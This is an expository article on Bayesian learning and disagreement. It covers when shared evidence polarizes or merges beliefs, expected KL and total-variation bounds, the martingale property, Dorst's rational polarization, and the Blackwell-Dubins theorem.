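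Danenberg suggests that something similar may happen when the public comes to see certain mixed positions as inconsistent. Whether people have learned this from shared information is an empirical question outside the model. Such polarization need not be rare in the model. In one of Danenberg's examples, both agents think it likely in advance, though the more likely it is, the smaller it has to be.

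### Does polarization show that someone is irrational?

In 1979 Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper gave people who disagreed about the death penalty the same set of conflicting studies on whether it deters crime. Both sides became more confident in their original views. Ross and Craig Anderson later wrote that such behaviour stands "in contrast to any normative strategy imaginable" for handling new evidence. Alexander Zimper and Alexander Ludwig wrote in 2009 that the standard model of rational Bayesian learning cannot explain diverging beliefs.

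The impossibility theorem for one issue supports this view. So do older results showing that beliefs converge as evidence accumulates, although these depend on assumptions that Nielsen and Stewart reject. Economists who accept the view have looked for explanations in departures from Bayesian updating. Danenberg lists confirmation bias, short-term memory, failure to notice that sources repeat each other, and aversion to ambiguity, the last from the work of Baliga and colleagues.

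In 2014, Alan Jern, Kai-min Chang and Charles Kemp constructed Bayesian accounts of some earlier polarization experiments. These accounts assume that people hold different beliefs about a side question. For example, someone who thinks that deterrence studies usually have bad methods can reasonably interpret a mixed set of them differently from someone who trusts such studies. Nielsen and Stewart conclude more generally that polarization does not prove irrationality. Their examples don't need extreme priors, and they see nothing unreasonable in the priors they use.

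The two sides are partly considering different cases. The impossibility theorem concerns a single ordered issue with a shared likelihood, whereas the Bayesian accounts all involve a parameter with more than one dimension. A psychologist who asks only about deterrence and finds that opinions have moved in opposite directions cannot tell which case applies.

A stronger objection to the Bayesian accounts is that if people may hold any beliefs about side questions, some prior will justify almost any movement on the main one. Finding a prior that would make the subjects' behaviour rational does not show that they held it. Someone who thinks that reason restricts priors as well as updating can also accept all of these theorems and still call the polarized parties irrational, on the ground that at least one of them began with a prior that no one should hold. Nielsen and Stewart direct their argument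 at people who take Bayesian updating, with freely chosen priors, as the whole standard of rationality.

Researchers could settle part of the dispute by asking people about the side questions as well as the main one, before and after the evidence, and calculating the log-ratio range between any two people. If that range grew by more than errors in the answers could produce, the two people did not share a likelihood or did not follow Bayes' rule. Polarization in the sense of stochastic dominance would show the same thing, but polarization about deterrence alone would not.

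## The distance to expect after new evidence

Before the trial, A gave only a 7.8% probability to the positive result that put A and B 54 percentage points apart about the drug. A negative result would have lowered A's probability that the drug works from 10% to 4.3% and B's from 1% to 0.4%, and the KL divergence of A's belief from B's would have fallen from 0.144 to 0.064. The divergence after a positive result is 0.643, so the divergence A expected before the trial was 0.078 × 0.643 + 0.922 × 0.064, or 0.109. A therefore expected the trial to bring their beliefs closer, although a positive result would push them much further apart.

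### Why A never expects D(A||B) to grow

The same holds for any two priors and any evidence, provided that the agents share a likelihood and D(A||B) is finite. The divergence between their joint beliefs about θ and the evidence x is then just D(A||B). By the chain rule, it is also the divergence between their predictive distributions, p_A and p_B, plus A's average of the divergence between their posteriors, A′ and B′. Therefore

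A's average of D(A′||B′) = D(A||B) − D(p_A||p_B)

For the trial, A's average is 0.1445 − 0.0355 = 0.1090. KL divergence is never negative, so A's average cannot exceed the current divergence, and the two are equal only if A and B predict the evidence identically.

In the equation, D(A||B) is the lead in log score that A expects to have over B once θ is known. If x is observed first, A expects to gain D(p_A||p_B) of that lead by predicting x better than B does, and the rest by predicting θ better after seeing x.

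The average uses A's predictive distribution, and using B's can give a different answer. Suppose a patient has either an infection or an allergy, and Ruth gives infection a probability of 0.4 while Sam gives it 0.6. If it is an infection, Ruth gives a bacterial cause a probability of 0.9 and Sam gives it 0.3. The KL divergence of Ruth's diagnosis from Sam's, D(Ruth||Sam), is 0.399. A test will show whether the patient has an infection. If so, the divergence rises to 0.794, and if not, it falls to zero. Ruth therefore expects a divergence of 0.4 × 0.794, or 0.318, but Sam expects 0.6 × 0.794, or 0.476. Sam expects D(Ruth||Sam) to grow because he thinks the patient probably has an infection, and they disagree about its cause. The equation still holds with the names swapped, so Sam expects D(Sam||Ruth) to fall from 0.701 to 0.620.

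An outsider can expect the KL divergence between A's and B's beliefs to rise, whichever direction it is measured in. For example, someone who knows that the drug works gives the trial a 60% chance of a positive result, and so expects the KL divergence of A's belief from B's to rise from 0.144 to 0.411.

Engineers know this result from tracking a hidden, changing state through noisy measurements. A filter is the running posterior for the state, and it may start from the wrong prior. *Converse Results on Filter Stability Criteria and Stochastic Non-Linear Observability* (McDonald and Yüksel, 2018) credits J. M. C. Clark, Daniel Ocone and C. Coumarbatch with showing that the KL divergence of the correct filter from the wrong one is a supermartingale, a quantity whose expected future value never exceeds its present one. *Variance Decay Property for Filter Stability* (Kim and Mehta, 2023) states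 that the initial divergence is at least the expected divergence between the filters plus the divergence between their predictions of the measurements. The equation becomes an inequality because the state moves. By the data-processing inequality, two beliefs about where the state is now diverge no more than the corresponding beliefs about its whole path.

This literature uses the correct prior in place of A's, so the average is the one that would occur over many repetitions. For two people with opinions, A's average is only A's forecast. It matches the real average if A's prior and the shared likelihood are both right, but it may not if the likelihood model excludes the true distribution.

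### What happens to the other measures

A and B are now looking for a wreck that lies in one of four zones, numbered from west to east and one kilometre apart. A gives the zones probabilities of 0.10, 0.45, 0.44 and 0.01, and B gives them 0.01, 0.44, 0.45 and 0.10. They will learn from a survey whether the wreck is in the western half (zones 1 and 2) or the eastern half.

| Measure | Before the survey | If west | If east | A's average afterwards |
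|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.100 | 0.160 | 0.160 | 0.160 |
| KL, A from B | 0.207 | 0.236 | 0.128 | 0.187 |
| Squared Hellinger | 0.094 | 0.084 | 0.084 | 0.084 |
| Difference between mean positions, km | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

Both searchers know that the total variation distance between their beliefs will rise from 0.10 to about 0.16, whichever half the survey reports. A still expects D(A||B) to fall by 0.020, the divergence between their predictions for the survey (55% west for A and 45% for B). By symmetry, B expects D(B||A) to fall by the same amount. The squared Hellinger distance and the difference between their means are both certain to fall.

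Total variation rises because the survey rules out about half of each searcher's probability, so Bayes' rule roughly doubles the rest, and the gaps between the searchers roughly double too. If the wreck is in the west, the gap on zone 1 grows from 9 points to 16, with A at 18% and B at 2%. The survey also removes the disagreement about which half the wreck is in, but that disagreement did not add to total variation separately from the disagreement about zones.

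Doubling is also the limit. For any θ and x, writing L for the likelihood of x given θ,

p_A(x) × [A′(θ) − B′(θ)] = L × [A(θ) − B(θ)] + [p_B(x) − p_A(x)] × B′(θ)

Now take absolute values, add them up over every θ and x, and halve the result. The left side becomes A's average total variation after the evidence. On the right, the first term gives the total variation between the priors and the second gives the total variation between the predictions, so

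A's average of TV(A′, B′) ≤ TV(A, B) + TV(p_A, p_B) ≤ 2 TV(A, B)

The last step is the data-processing inequality. The same argument works for B's average. The factor of 2 cannot be reduced. For example, if A's probabilities were 0.01, 0.495, 0.495 and 0, and B's were the same in reverse order, the survey would raise their total variation from 0.01 to 0.0198. A long series of observations counts as one piece of evidence, so two people who differ by 0.01 cannot expect to differ by more than 0.02, however much evidence they plan to collect. The actual distance can still be larger, as it was for A and B after the trial.

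For Hellinger distance there is an exact equation, but its weights belong to neither agent. The Hellinger affinity between two distributions is Σ √(A(θ) × B(θ)), which equals 1 − H²/2. Since the likelihood is shared, the affinity between the agents' joint beliefs equals the affinity between their priors, and splitting the joint beliefs by x gives

Σ √(p_A(x) × p_B(x)) × affinity(A′, B′) = affinity(A, B)

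Each result's weight is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the two agents gave it. In the search for the wreck, the weights add up to 0.995 and the affinity after either report is 0.958, and multiplying these gives the original affinity of 0.953. The weights never add up to more than 1, so if we rescale them into probabilities, the average affinity after the evidence cannot be lower than the original. The average can fall if we use an agent's own probabilities instead. For example, Sam expects his squared Hellinger distance from Ruth to rise from 0.252 to 0.259 when the test shows whether the patient has an infection.

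### How evidence treats the truth on average

The KL equation also says something about a single learner. Let A be someone who already knows the true value θ*, and let B be a learner who gives it a prior probability b. Then D(A||B) is −log b, and after the evidence it is −log b′, where b′ is B's posterior probability for the truth. A's predictive distribution is just the likelihood under θ*. Substituting all this into the equation gives

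average of log b′ = log b + D(likelihood under θ* || p_B)

A learner's log probability for the truth, averaged over evidence that the true value generates, never falls below its value before the evidence, log b.

*Bayesian Inference Does Not Lead You Astray... On Average* (Francetich and Kreps, 2014) illustrates this with a die. Alice thinks there is a 10% chance that the die is loaded, in which case it shows a five with probability 1/5 and each other face with probability 4/25. If the die is loaded, her first throw has an 80% chance of showing something other than a five, which would lower her probability that it is loaded to 8/83, or about 9.6%. A five would raise it to 2/17, or about 11.8%. Her average probability after the throw is 10.064%. It had to be at least 10%, because by Jensen's inequality the average of b′ is at least the exponential of the average of log b′.

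I. J. Good published the logarithmic version in 1965 and credited it to Alan Turing. Francetich and Kreps asked many colleagues in economics and statistics whether they knew the result for ordinary probabilities. None did, and none was surprised by it, though the more ardent Bayesians complained that the statement was unnatural. They had a point, because the learner cannot compute this average without already knowing the truth. An observer can use it to predict how a Bayesian whose likelihoods are accurate will fare.

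The result limits how often evidence can mislead. According to Francetich and Kreps, the chance that the learner's probability for the truth is below ε at any given time is at most log b / log ε. With a prior b of 10% and ε of one in a thousand, that chance is at most a third. Averaging 1/b′ instead gives a much tighter limit for the same numbers, 1%. Since b′ = b × L/p_B(x), the average of 1/b′ under the true likelihood is at most 1/b, so the chance of being below ε is at most ε/b.

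### What each agent expects the other to conclude

By A's own estimate, A's posterior probability will on average equal A's prior. If A expected to become more confident that the drug works, A would already have reason to be more confident. A's probability has a 7.8% chance of rising to 77% and a 92.2% chance of falling to 4.3%, which average to A's prior of 10%. Economists and probabilists call this equality the martingale property, and philosophers call it Reflection.

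Each learner expects the trial to move the other's probability a little towards their own, on average over the possible results. A thinks a positive result is three times as likely as B does, and so expects B's probability to rise from 1% to 2.2%. B expects A's to fall from 10% to 6.2%. The rise A expects depends on the unlikely positive result, since a negative one would lower B's probability. With two independent trials, A expects B to reach 4.3%, and with evidence that settled the question, A would expect B to reach 10%.

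Kartik, Lee and Suen (2020) prove in *Information Validates the Prior* that this happens generally under two conditions on the order of the possible values of θ. Suppose B has the higher mean.

* The priors must be ordered by likelihood ratio, so that the ratio of B's probability to A's never falls as θ increases.
* The evidence must have the monotone likelihood-ratio property, which means that its possible results can be put in an order such that higher results favour higher values of θ.

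A then expects the evidence to lower B's posterior mean towards A's prior mean, but not past it, and expects more informative evidence to bring it closer. B likewise expects the evidence to raise A's posterior mean towards B's prior mean. One experiment is more informative than another if we could reproduce the second's results by adding noise to the first's, without knowing θ. When θ has only two possible values, both conditions hold automatically and the theorem is equivalent to the one about Alice's die.

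The proof compares A's and B's forecasts of B's posterior mean. Suppose the agents have seen the less informative result and are waiting for the more informative one. Their current beliefs are still ordered, so A expects lower results than B does. B's posterior mean increases with the result, so A's forecast of that mean is lower than B's. B's forecast equals B's current mean by the martingale property. A therefore expects the extra information to lower B's mean, and averaging over the less informative results gives the theorem.

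The two physicists' priors are normal, with variance 1 and means of 0 and 1. Each physicist's new mean is halfway between the old mean and the instrument's reading. The first expects a reading of 0 and the second expects a reading of 1, so each expects the other's mean to end at 1/2.

The theorem has three parts, and Kartik and colleagues work out what each one needs:

| A's expectation of B's posterior mean | Condition on the priors | Condition on the evidence |
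|---|---|---|
| It moves towards A's prior mean | B's prior is higher by stochastic dominance | monotone likelihood ratio |
| It does not move past A's prior mean | ordered by likelihood ratio | none |
| It moves further with more informative evidence | ordered by likelihood ratio | monotone likelihood ratio for the more informative evidence only |

Their appendix gives an example in which the condition on the evidence fails and A expects B to move away. The parameter is 1, 2 or 3, and the evidence shows only whether it is 2. A is certain that it is 1, while B has ruled out 1 but not 2 or 3. A is therefore sure the evidence will show that the parameter is not 2, and that B will then conclude it is 3. The same thing can happen when neither of them has ruled out any value. If A's probabilities are 0.97, 0.02 and 0.01 and B's are 0.01, 0.59 and 0.40, A's mean is 1.04 and A expects B's mean to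 rise from 2.39 to 2.93. The result for KL divergence needs no ordering conditions. In this second case A still expects D(A||B) to fall, from 4.33 to 3.55, because A expects the evidence to rule out 2, the value B thought most likely.

When both conditions hold, each agent also expects the difference between their means to shrink, and to shrink more with better evidence. The wreck search meets both conditions, and the searchers' means move closer while the total variation between their beliefs grows. Whether they should expect to disagree less therefore depends on whether they care about the wreck's rough location or the exact zone to search. Kartik and colleagues call the difference in means a coarse measure, and mention a similar result by Enrico Zanardo for a family of measures that includes KL divergence.

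The theorem also applies when everyone starts with the same prior, because private information can later make their beliefs differ. Kartik and colleagues consider a seller who knows how good a product is and can pay for a public test. In equilibrium, sellers whose quality is above some cutoff take the test, so buyers infer from the test that the product is above the cutoff. A seller exactly at the cutoff has the worst product in that group and expects the test to lower the buyers' estimate. That seller expects a more informative test to lower it further, so fewer sellers take the test when it is more informative.

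### Can people foresee their own polarization?

The martingale property is central to a dispute about political opinion. In *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian*, the philosopher Kevin Dorst accepts that Bayesians can polarize, as in examples by Nielsen and Stewart and others. But in those examples, only someone who knows more than the agents can predict which way each will move. Dorst argues that real people can often predict which way their own opinions will move.

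Dorst's evidence comes partly from ordinary life. Someone who owns a book by Thomas Piketty and one by Steven Pinker can know before reading them which will make the economic system look worse. The philosopher G. A. Cohen chose between Oxford and Harvard when most Oxford students accepted the analytic/synthetic distinction and most Harvard students rejected it. Cohen had no view, and his choice was no evidence about the distinction, but it made the direction of his later opinion predictable. College students are a weaker case. In one study, 30.3% became more liberal and 16.8% more conservative, and Dorst admits that a violation is hard to prove from such figures.

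The more careful argument concerns two issues at once. Nathan, who has no political opinions yet, gives a probability of 1/2 to the claim that abortion is wrong and 1/2 to the claim that guns increase safety, and sees no connection between them. His probability that the claims are both true or both false is therefore 1/2. But he knows that most people come to accept both or reject both. If he thinks there is at least a 40% chance that he will become at least 70% confident of each claim, and the same chance that he will become at least 70% confident that each is false, then he expects his probability that they are both true or both false to rise to at least 56% on average. A Bayesian would expect it to stay at 50% on average.

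Dorst generalises this to any starting probabilities Nathan might have and any connection he might see between the claims. The argument assumes that Nathan expects his future opinions on the two claims to be positively correlated, and that he does not expect to see the claims themselves as less positively correlated than he does now. For a Bayesian, the present covariance between two claims equals the expected future covariance plus the covariance between the future opinions. The two assumptions make that sum larger than the present covariance, so Nathan cannot be a Bayesian and satisfy both.

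A Bayesian has a natural way to deny the second premise, though Dorst thinks denying it would be bizarre. Suppose Nathan thinks that one side of politics is generally right but does not know which. If the conservatives are right, each claim has a probability of 0.7, independently of the other, and if the liberals are right, 0.3. He then gives a probability of 58% to the claims being both true or both false. If he later learns which side is right, that probability is still 58%, but the covariance falls from 0.04 to zero because he now knows what connected the claims. He never treats one claim as evidence against the other.

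This defence is harder to accept when opinions are strong. If Nathan expects to end up either 90% confident in both claims or 10% confident in both, consistency requires him to already give an 82% chance that both are true or both are false. Few people without political opinions would say that about abortion and guns. A reader of *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian* suggested that Nathan's probability might jump when he learns what the parties believe. Dorst replied that anyone about to become political already knows what the parties believe.

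*Rational Polarization* (Dorst, 2023) argues that people who violate the martingale property can still be rational, because rational people do not always know which opinions are rational for them. When they do not, Dorst calls their evidence ambiguous. In the main example, Haley wants to know whether a fair coin landed heads. If it did, she sees a word with letters missing, such as "planet" without its L and N, and if not, she sees a string that no word fits. She has seven seconds to look for a word. Suppose she finds the word half the time when there is one.

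| Situation | Prior probability | Haley's probability for heads, standard Bayesian | Haley's probability for heads, Dorst |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is a word and she finds it | 1/4 | 1 | 1 |
| There is a word and she misses it | 1/4 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| There is no word | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Average | | 0.50 | 0.58 |

On the standard account, Haley learns only whether she found a word. Dorst holds that a string with a completion looks more like a word, and that she should respond to this even if she cannot be sure she is seeing it. Her probability that the string has a completion is then never further from the truth than the standard one and sometimes closer, yet she can expect it to rise. Dorst proves that without ambiguity, an update that a person should expect to improve their decisions always has the martingale property. A long series of ambiguous updates can make someone confident of something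 they would at first have rejected, even though each update was worth making. Dorst also reports an experiment that supports the claim that word searches polarize people.

*Contra Kevin Dorst's Rational Polarization* answers that Haley needs a prior over everything she might observe, including any impression that the string looks like a word. If she has such an impression, she should condition on it as part of her evidence, and if she does not, she cannot respond to it. Either way, her posterior beliefs average to 1/2. On this view, we should expect predictable shifts from people who cannot keep track of all their probabilities, and those shifts are a sign of error. Both sides accept that people often break the martingale property, but they disagree about whether doing so is bad reasoning.

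A comment on that reply adds a bet. If Haley expects to end at 0.52 for heads, a buyer can pay her $0.50 now for a ticket that pays a dollar on heads, and $0.48 now for the right to receive a matching ticket on tails after her search. The buyer has spent $0.98 and is sure to get a dollar. Haley could refuse to fix the second price in advance, but it is hard to see why she would turn down more than she expects the ticket to be worth to her.

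Zollman and Dorst (2024), in *Reflection, Introspection, and Book*, examine when such bets succeed against someone who is unsure of their own probabilities. In their example, a person will become certain of heads if a coin lands heads and will stay at 1/2 if it lands tails. If she knows that she always acts on her probabilities, she can infer from offering even odds that the coin landed tails. She either draws that conclusion, which ends the violation, or exposes herself to a sure loss. She can avoid this dilemma only if the bookmaker must fix every bet and price beforehand. If her actions do not reliably reveal her probabilities, the violation can last, but it is unclear what a sure loss would show about her. Zollman and Dorst leave open which standard of coherence applies to people whose actions do not reliably reveal their beliefs.

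## Unlimited shared evidence: agreement or lasting disagreement

A never expects new evidence to increase the KL divergence of A's beliefs from B's. But the divergence could keep falling without ever reaching zero, so two people who watched the same coin forever might still disagree. In 1962, David Blackwell and Lester Dubins gave the classic answer to whether shared evidence leads to agreement. Parmigiani (2012), in *The Contributions of David Blackwell to Bayesian Decision Theory*, summarizes it as "All rational (and not too opinionated) agents will agree given enough common data." Most of the later debate is about what counts as too opinionated.

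### The Blackwell-Dubins theorem

Suppose A and B watch the same endless sequence of observations. Their predictive distributions, p_A and p_B, give probabilities to every event about the sequence, including events that no finite number of observations could settle, such as a long-run frequency of heads above one half. By the Blackwell–Dubins theorem, if p_A is absolutely continuous with respect to p_B, then A gives probability 1 to merging, meaning that the total variation distance between their beliefs about the rest of the sequence goes to zero, so they eventually agree closely on every future event at once.

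The proof in QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, an online economics lecture, follows a single number, the ratio of the probabilities that A and B gave to the data so far:

r_n = p_A(x₁, …, x_n) / p_B(x₁, …, x_n)

Absolute continuity guarantees that there is a corresponding ratio r for the whole infinite sequence, and r_n is B's expectation of r after n observations. For the rest of the sequence, the ratio of A's probabilities to B's is r/r_n. Total variation is half the average distance of such a ratio from 1, so

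TV after n observations = (B's expectation of |r − r_n|) / (2 r_n)

As data accumulate, r_n converges to r and the numerator goes to zero. (If r has no upper limit, the proof first cuts it off at a large value and then raises the cut-off.) The denominator could make the argument fail only if r were zero, and A gives that probability zero.

In QuantEcon's example, a sceptic with a Beta(1, 8) prior and an optimist with a Beta(8, 1) prior watch a coin that lands heads with probability 0.65. The total variation between their beliefs falls from 0.99 to 0.23 after 600 tosses. It shrinks roughly like 5.85/√n, so reaching 0.01 would take about 340,000 tosses. The optimist predicts the tosses better overall, but the advantage is limited. The probability the sceptic gave the observed tosses, divided by the probability the optimist gave them, settles near 1/76, which is the ratio of their prior densities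 at 0.65. If two people were instead certain that the probability of heads was 2/3 and 1/3 respectively, every head would double this ratio and every tail would halve it, so it would never settle.

An endless sequence of tosses reveals the coin's bias, so here the distance between beliefs about the future equals the distance between posteriors about the bias. This equality can fail for a parameter that the tosses don't reveal. For example, if two people disagree about which mint made the coin, and the mint has no effect on the tosses, their beliefs about the tosses can merge while they disagree about the mint forever.

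The theorem's conclusion holds with probability 1 under A's own beliefs. In an extreme example from Liang, someone who is certain that a parameter is 0 will never learn any other value, but still gives probability 1 to learning the truth. The philosopher Clark Glymour complained that such theorems do not show that a Bayesian will reach the truth, only that the Bayesian is certain of reaching it. Gordon Belot counts this certainty against Bayesianism, because it forbids a reasonable modesty.

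The theorem does not cover even the coin with a bias of 0.65, because the sceptic and the optimist both gave probability zero to a long-run frequency of exactly 0.65. Their posteriors still merge because, by the Bernstein-von Mises theorem, both approach the same normal distribution, centred on the observed frequency. The Bernstein-von Mises theorem does not guarantee merging when neither learner's models include anything close to the truth.

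### All future events or only the next one

Blackwell and Dubins's theorem covers every future event, but people often care only about the next few. Kalai and Lehrer (1992) therefore distinguished this strong merging from weak merging, in which only forecasts of the near future need to become close. They wanted to know whether players in an endlessly repeated game reach an equilibrium, where no player would gain by changing strategy alone. They showed that rational players come close to one if the actual course of play is absolutely continuous with respect to what the players expect.

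Two learners' forecasts for the next toss can converge while their beliefs about the whole future remain completely different. Carl is certain that the coin is fair, while a new learner, Ivy, spreads her belief evenly over all biases from 0 to 1. After k heads in n tosses, Ivy gives heads on the next toss a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 2), by Laplace's rule. If the coin is fair, her forecast approaches Carl's 1/2. But Carl gives probability 1 to a long-run frequency of exactly 1/2 and Ivy gives it probability 0, so the total variation between their beliefs about the whole future is always 1.

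Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, notes that Laplace's rule merges weakly with every coin of fixed bias, while no learner can merge strongly with all of them. To do so, a learner would have to give positive probability to each possible long-run frequency. There are uncountably many of these, and only countably many exclusive events can have positive probability. Leike also describes a still weaker kind, due to Ehud Lehrer and Rann Smorodinsky, which allows forecasts to stay apart on a vanishing share of occasions. The ratio r_n distinguishes all three:

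| Kind of merging | What becomes close | Enough if, with A-probability 1 | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Beliefs about the whole future | r_n stays bounded | The sceptic and the optimist |
| Weak | Forecasts of the next few observations | r_(n+1)/r_n goes to 1 | Carl and Ivy |
| Almost weak | The same forecasts, except on a vanishing share of occasions | (log r_n)/n goes to 0 | A expects heads every time, and B agrees except at tosses 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, where B gives heads 1/2 |

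One can also tell from forecasts of single observations whether strong merging will occur. Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando (2026), in *Algorithmic Randomness and the Weak Merging of Computable Probability Measures*, cite a criterion of Kabanov, Liptser and Shiryaev for yes-or-no observations. If both agents give every finite sequence positive probability, p_A is absolutely continuous with respect to p_B exactly when A is certain that the squared Hellinger distances between their successive forecasts have a finite sum. The sceptic's and the optimist's forecasts differ by 7/(n + 9) after n tosses, and the squares of these gaps have a finite sum. If the coin is fair, Ivy's forecast typically differs from Carl's by about 1/(2√n), so the squared gaps shrink like 1/n and their sum is infinite.

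### A limit on the total disagreement

The Blackwell-Dubins theorem gives no time by which two agents will agree. KL divergence gives a more definite result, a bound on their disagreement about the next observation, summed over all future steps.

The chain rule splits the KL divergence between p_A and p_B over the first n observations into a sum with one term per observation. Each term is A's expectation of the KL divergence between their forecasts at that point. If A and B share a likelihood, their predictions never diverge more than their beliefs about the parameter, so the sum cannot exceed the divergence between their priors:

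A's expected total KL between forecasts, over all time ≤ D(A||B)

For the drug, D(A||B) is 0.144. By Pinsker's inequality, forecasts more than 0.1 apart in total variation have a KL divergence above 0.02. A therefore expects the two learners' forecasts to be that far apart in at most 0.144/0.02, or about 7, periods, however many patients they observe.

A second bound needs no shared likelihood. Suppose A holds one definite hypothesis about how the data arise, and B gives that hypothesis weight w among others. The earlier limit for someone who gives a little weight to another person's view then applies to their predictions:

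A's expected total KL between forecasts, over all time ≤ log(1/w)

With w = 0.01 the total is at most 4.6, so A expects the forecasts to differ by more than 0.1 in at most about 230 periods. If A's hypothesis is true, this bound also applies to the average number of such periods over many repetitions.

*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) credits Ray Solomonoff, who studied prediction by mixtures of all computable hypotheses, with a total bound of this kind in 1978. *Convergence and Error Bounds for Universal Prediction of Nonbinary Sequences* derives the bound through log(1/w). *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) has a version for two mixtures of the same hypotheses. If A's weights are never more than C times B's, the divergence is at most log C. In the drug example, C is 10 and the bound is 2.3, much looser than 0.144.

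The economics paper *Entropy bounds on Bayesian learning* (Gossner and Tomala, 2008) bounds the expected average distance between forecasts over n periods by a function of the KL divergence D over those periods. Pinsker's inequality gives a simple bound of this form, √(D/(2n)). If D is 4.6, the expected average total variation over 1,000 periods is at most 0.048.

The bound is easiest to see when every hypothesis makes definite predictions. Hutter (2009), in *Discrete MDL Predicts in Total Variation*, considers a learner who predicts whatever most of the remaining weight favours. Each mistake eliminates at least half of that weight, but the true hypothesis is never eliminated, so a learner who began with 1% on the truth can make at most six mistakes.

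The bound limits the total KL divergence between the learners' forecasts, but not when they disagree. Suppose A is certain that a machine will print a million ones and then only zeros, while B gives this 1% and gives 99% to ones forever. Their forecasts are identical for a million periods, and the whole divergence of log(1/0.01) ≈ 4.6 comes in the next one. Throughout those million periods, the total variation between their beliefs about the whole future is 0.99. If each forecast covers the next h observations, every observation falls within at most h forecasts, so the limit becomes h × log(1/w). As Hutter notes, this leaves no explicit bound for an unlimited horizon.

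Opinions can also merge when D(P||Q) is infinite, as in the earlier example where P(n) is proportional to 1/n² and Q(n) halves at each step. The two priors give positive probability to the same values, so Blackwell and Dubins's theorem still applies. For Carl and Ivy the total also grows without limit, but it is at most log(n + 1) after n tosses, which is about 6.9 for the first 1,000 tosses, or 0.007 per toss.

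### The Consensus-or-Polarization Law

Nielsen and Stewart ask what happens when absolute continuity fails only in part. Their answer rests on a theorem of Henri Lebesgue, by which A's opinion is always a mixture of two parts:

p_A = δ × (a part absolutely continuous with respect to p_B) + (1 − δ) × (a part that B rules out)

B rules out the second part, meaning that some event has probability 1 under that part and probability 0 under p_B. Nielsen and Stewart call the weight δ the degree of absolute continuity.

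The Consensus-or-Polarization Law assumes that B gives positive probability to any finite evidence A might see, so that both can update on it, and that the evidence eventually settles every event in question. A then gives probability δ to merging with B, and probability 1 − δ to the total variation between them going to 1. A gives probability zero to any other outcome, such as the distance settling at 0.6 or oscillating forever.

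Suppose Gus gives probability 0.3 to the coin being exactly fair and spreads the other 0.7 evenly over all biases. Ivy spreads all her probability evenly, so she gives an exactly fair coin probability zero, and δ for Gus relative to Ivy is 0.7. The total variation between them always equals Gus's current probability that the coin is fair. It starts at 0.30, rises to 0.78 if 50 of the first 100 tosses land heads, and reaches 0.97 with 5,000 heads in 10,000 tosses. As the tosses continue, the total variation tends to 1 if the coin is fair and to 0 if it has any other bias. Gus therefore gives probability 0.7 to eventual agreement and 0.3 to lasting, complete disagreement.

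Ivy, by contrast, is certain that their opinions will merge, because Gus's opinion is a mixture that gives hers weight 0.7. She expects their total KL divergence over all time to be at most log(1/0.7), or about 0.36. So they disagree about whether their opinions will merge, even though they have seen the same tosses and know each other's priors.

The proof of the law uses the Blackwell-Dubins theorem several times. Both parts of A's opinion are absolutely continuous with respect to the whole, so A's beliefs merge with whichever part the data come from. If the data come from the part compatible with B, B's beliefs also merge with that part, so A and B merge by the triangle inequality. If the data come from the part that B rules out, some event has probability 1 under that part and 0 for B. No evidence can change either probability, so that part stays at distance 1 from B. Since A's beliefs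 merge with that part, the distance between A and B goes to 1. A assigns probability δ to the first case and 1 − δ to the second.

A converse follows, which Kalai and Lehrer had already proved under narrower assumptions. If A is certain that its opinion will merge with B's, then δ must be 1, so A's opinion must be absolutely continuous with respect to B's. When the evidence is shared and complete, the Blackwell-Dubins condition is therefore necessary as well as sufficient.

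### Which opinions merge, and along which data

So far, we have assumed that probabilities are countably additive, meaning that they add up over infinite sequences of mutually exclusive events as well as finite ones. Leonard Savage's foundation for subjective probability requires only finite additivity, so it allows someone to believe that a whole number was picked at random and that each number had probability zero.

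Pomatto, Al-Najjar and Sandroni (2014), in *Merging and Testing Opinions*, show that in Savage's framework even absolute continuity may not lead to merging. An opinion merges with every opinion that is absolutely continuous with respect to it exactly when it is not a mixture of two different probabilities that agree with it on all finite sequences of data. If it were such a mixture, each component would be absolutely continuous with respect to it, but data could never favour one component over the other. Countably additive opinions always meet this condition, because their probabilities for finite sequences determine all their other probabilities.

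Pomatto and colleagues apply this to the problem of exposing forecasters who know nothing without often failing honest experts. If forecasters may announce any opinion in Savage's sense, an ignorant one can pass any such test with high probability, whatever the data, by choosing at random among suitable opinions. If they may announce only opinions that merge with every compatible one, there is a test for which this fails, because whatever strategy the ignorant forecaster uses, some finite run of data would lead to certain rejection.

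Huttegger and colleagues make "with probability 1" more specific by identifying the data on which two agents merge. They use the theory of algorithmic randomness, which defines when a single infinite sequence looks random. A sequence is Martin-Löf random for agent A if it passes every statistical test of a certain computable kind against A's probabilities. For example, a sequence of coin flips with two thirds heads fails if A is certain that the coin is fair.

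The main theorem assumes that A and B both have computable probabilities and give positive probability to every finite sequence. It compares A with every such B for whom A's expected total KL divergence over all time is finite. The Martin-Löf random sequences are exactly those along which the KL divergences between next-observation forecasts have a finite sum for every B in this class. Requiring the expected total to be computable as well gives a slightly more permissive notion, Schnorr randomness. Huttegger and colleagues interpret the random sequences as the inductive assumptions built into A's prior. On that reading, A comes to agree with every B in this class exactly when the data fit all of A's assumptions.

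### Is absolute continuity a demand of reason?

Bayesians have long cited merging to answer the charge that their method makes science a matter of personal taste. In 1963 Ward Edwards, Harold Lindman and Savage suggested that approximate merging is one reason people call empirical research objective. In 1966 Patrick Suppes wrote that the exact form of a prior is not crucial, because a well-designed experiment will outweigh differences between priors. Nielsen and Stewart reply that this defence works only if rationality requires absolute continuity, and they see no good argument that it does.

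With finitely many possibilities, absolute continuity looks like a modest requirement, since it asks only that people not rule out what others consider possible. Ronald Miller and Chris Sanchirico suspect that this is why it seems so natural. They warn against extending the intuition to endless sequences, where there are uncountably many possibilities and everyone must give some of them probability zero. Nielsen and Stewart add that a rule requiring absolute continuity would have to specify one opinion with respect to which everyone else's must be absolutely continuous. In large spaces, no single opinion has all the others absolutely continuous with respect to it.

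One response is to count agreement about which events have probability zero as part of what makes a group a scientific community. John Earman mentions this possibility, though he doubts that merging deserves the attention it gets. Nielsen and Stewart answer that it comes close to begging the question. If a community by definition consists of people whose opinions are absolutely continuous with respect to each other, we can no longer ask whether real communities satisfy that condition.

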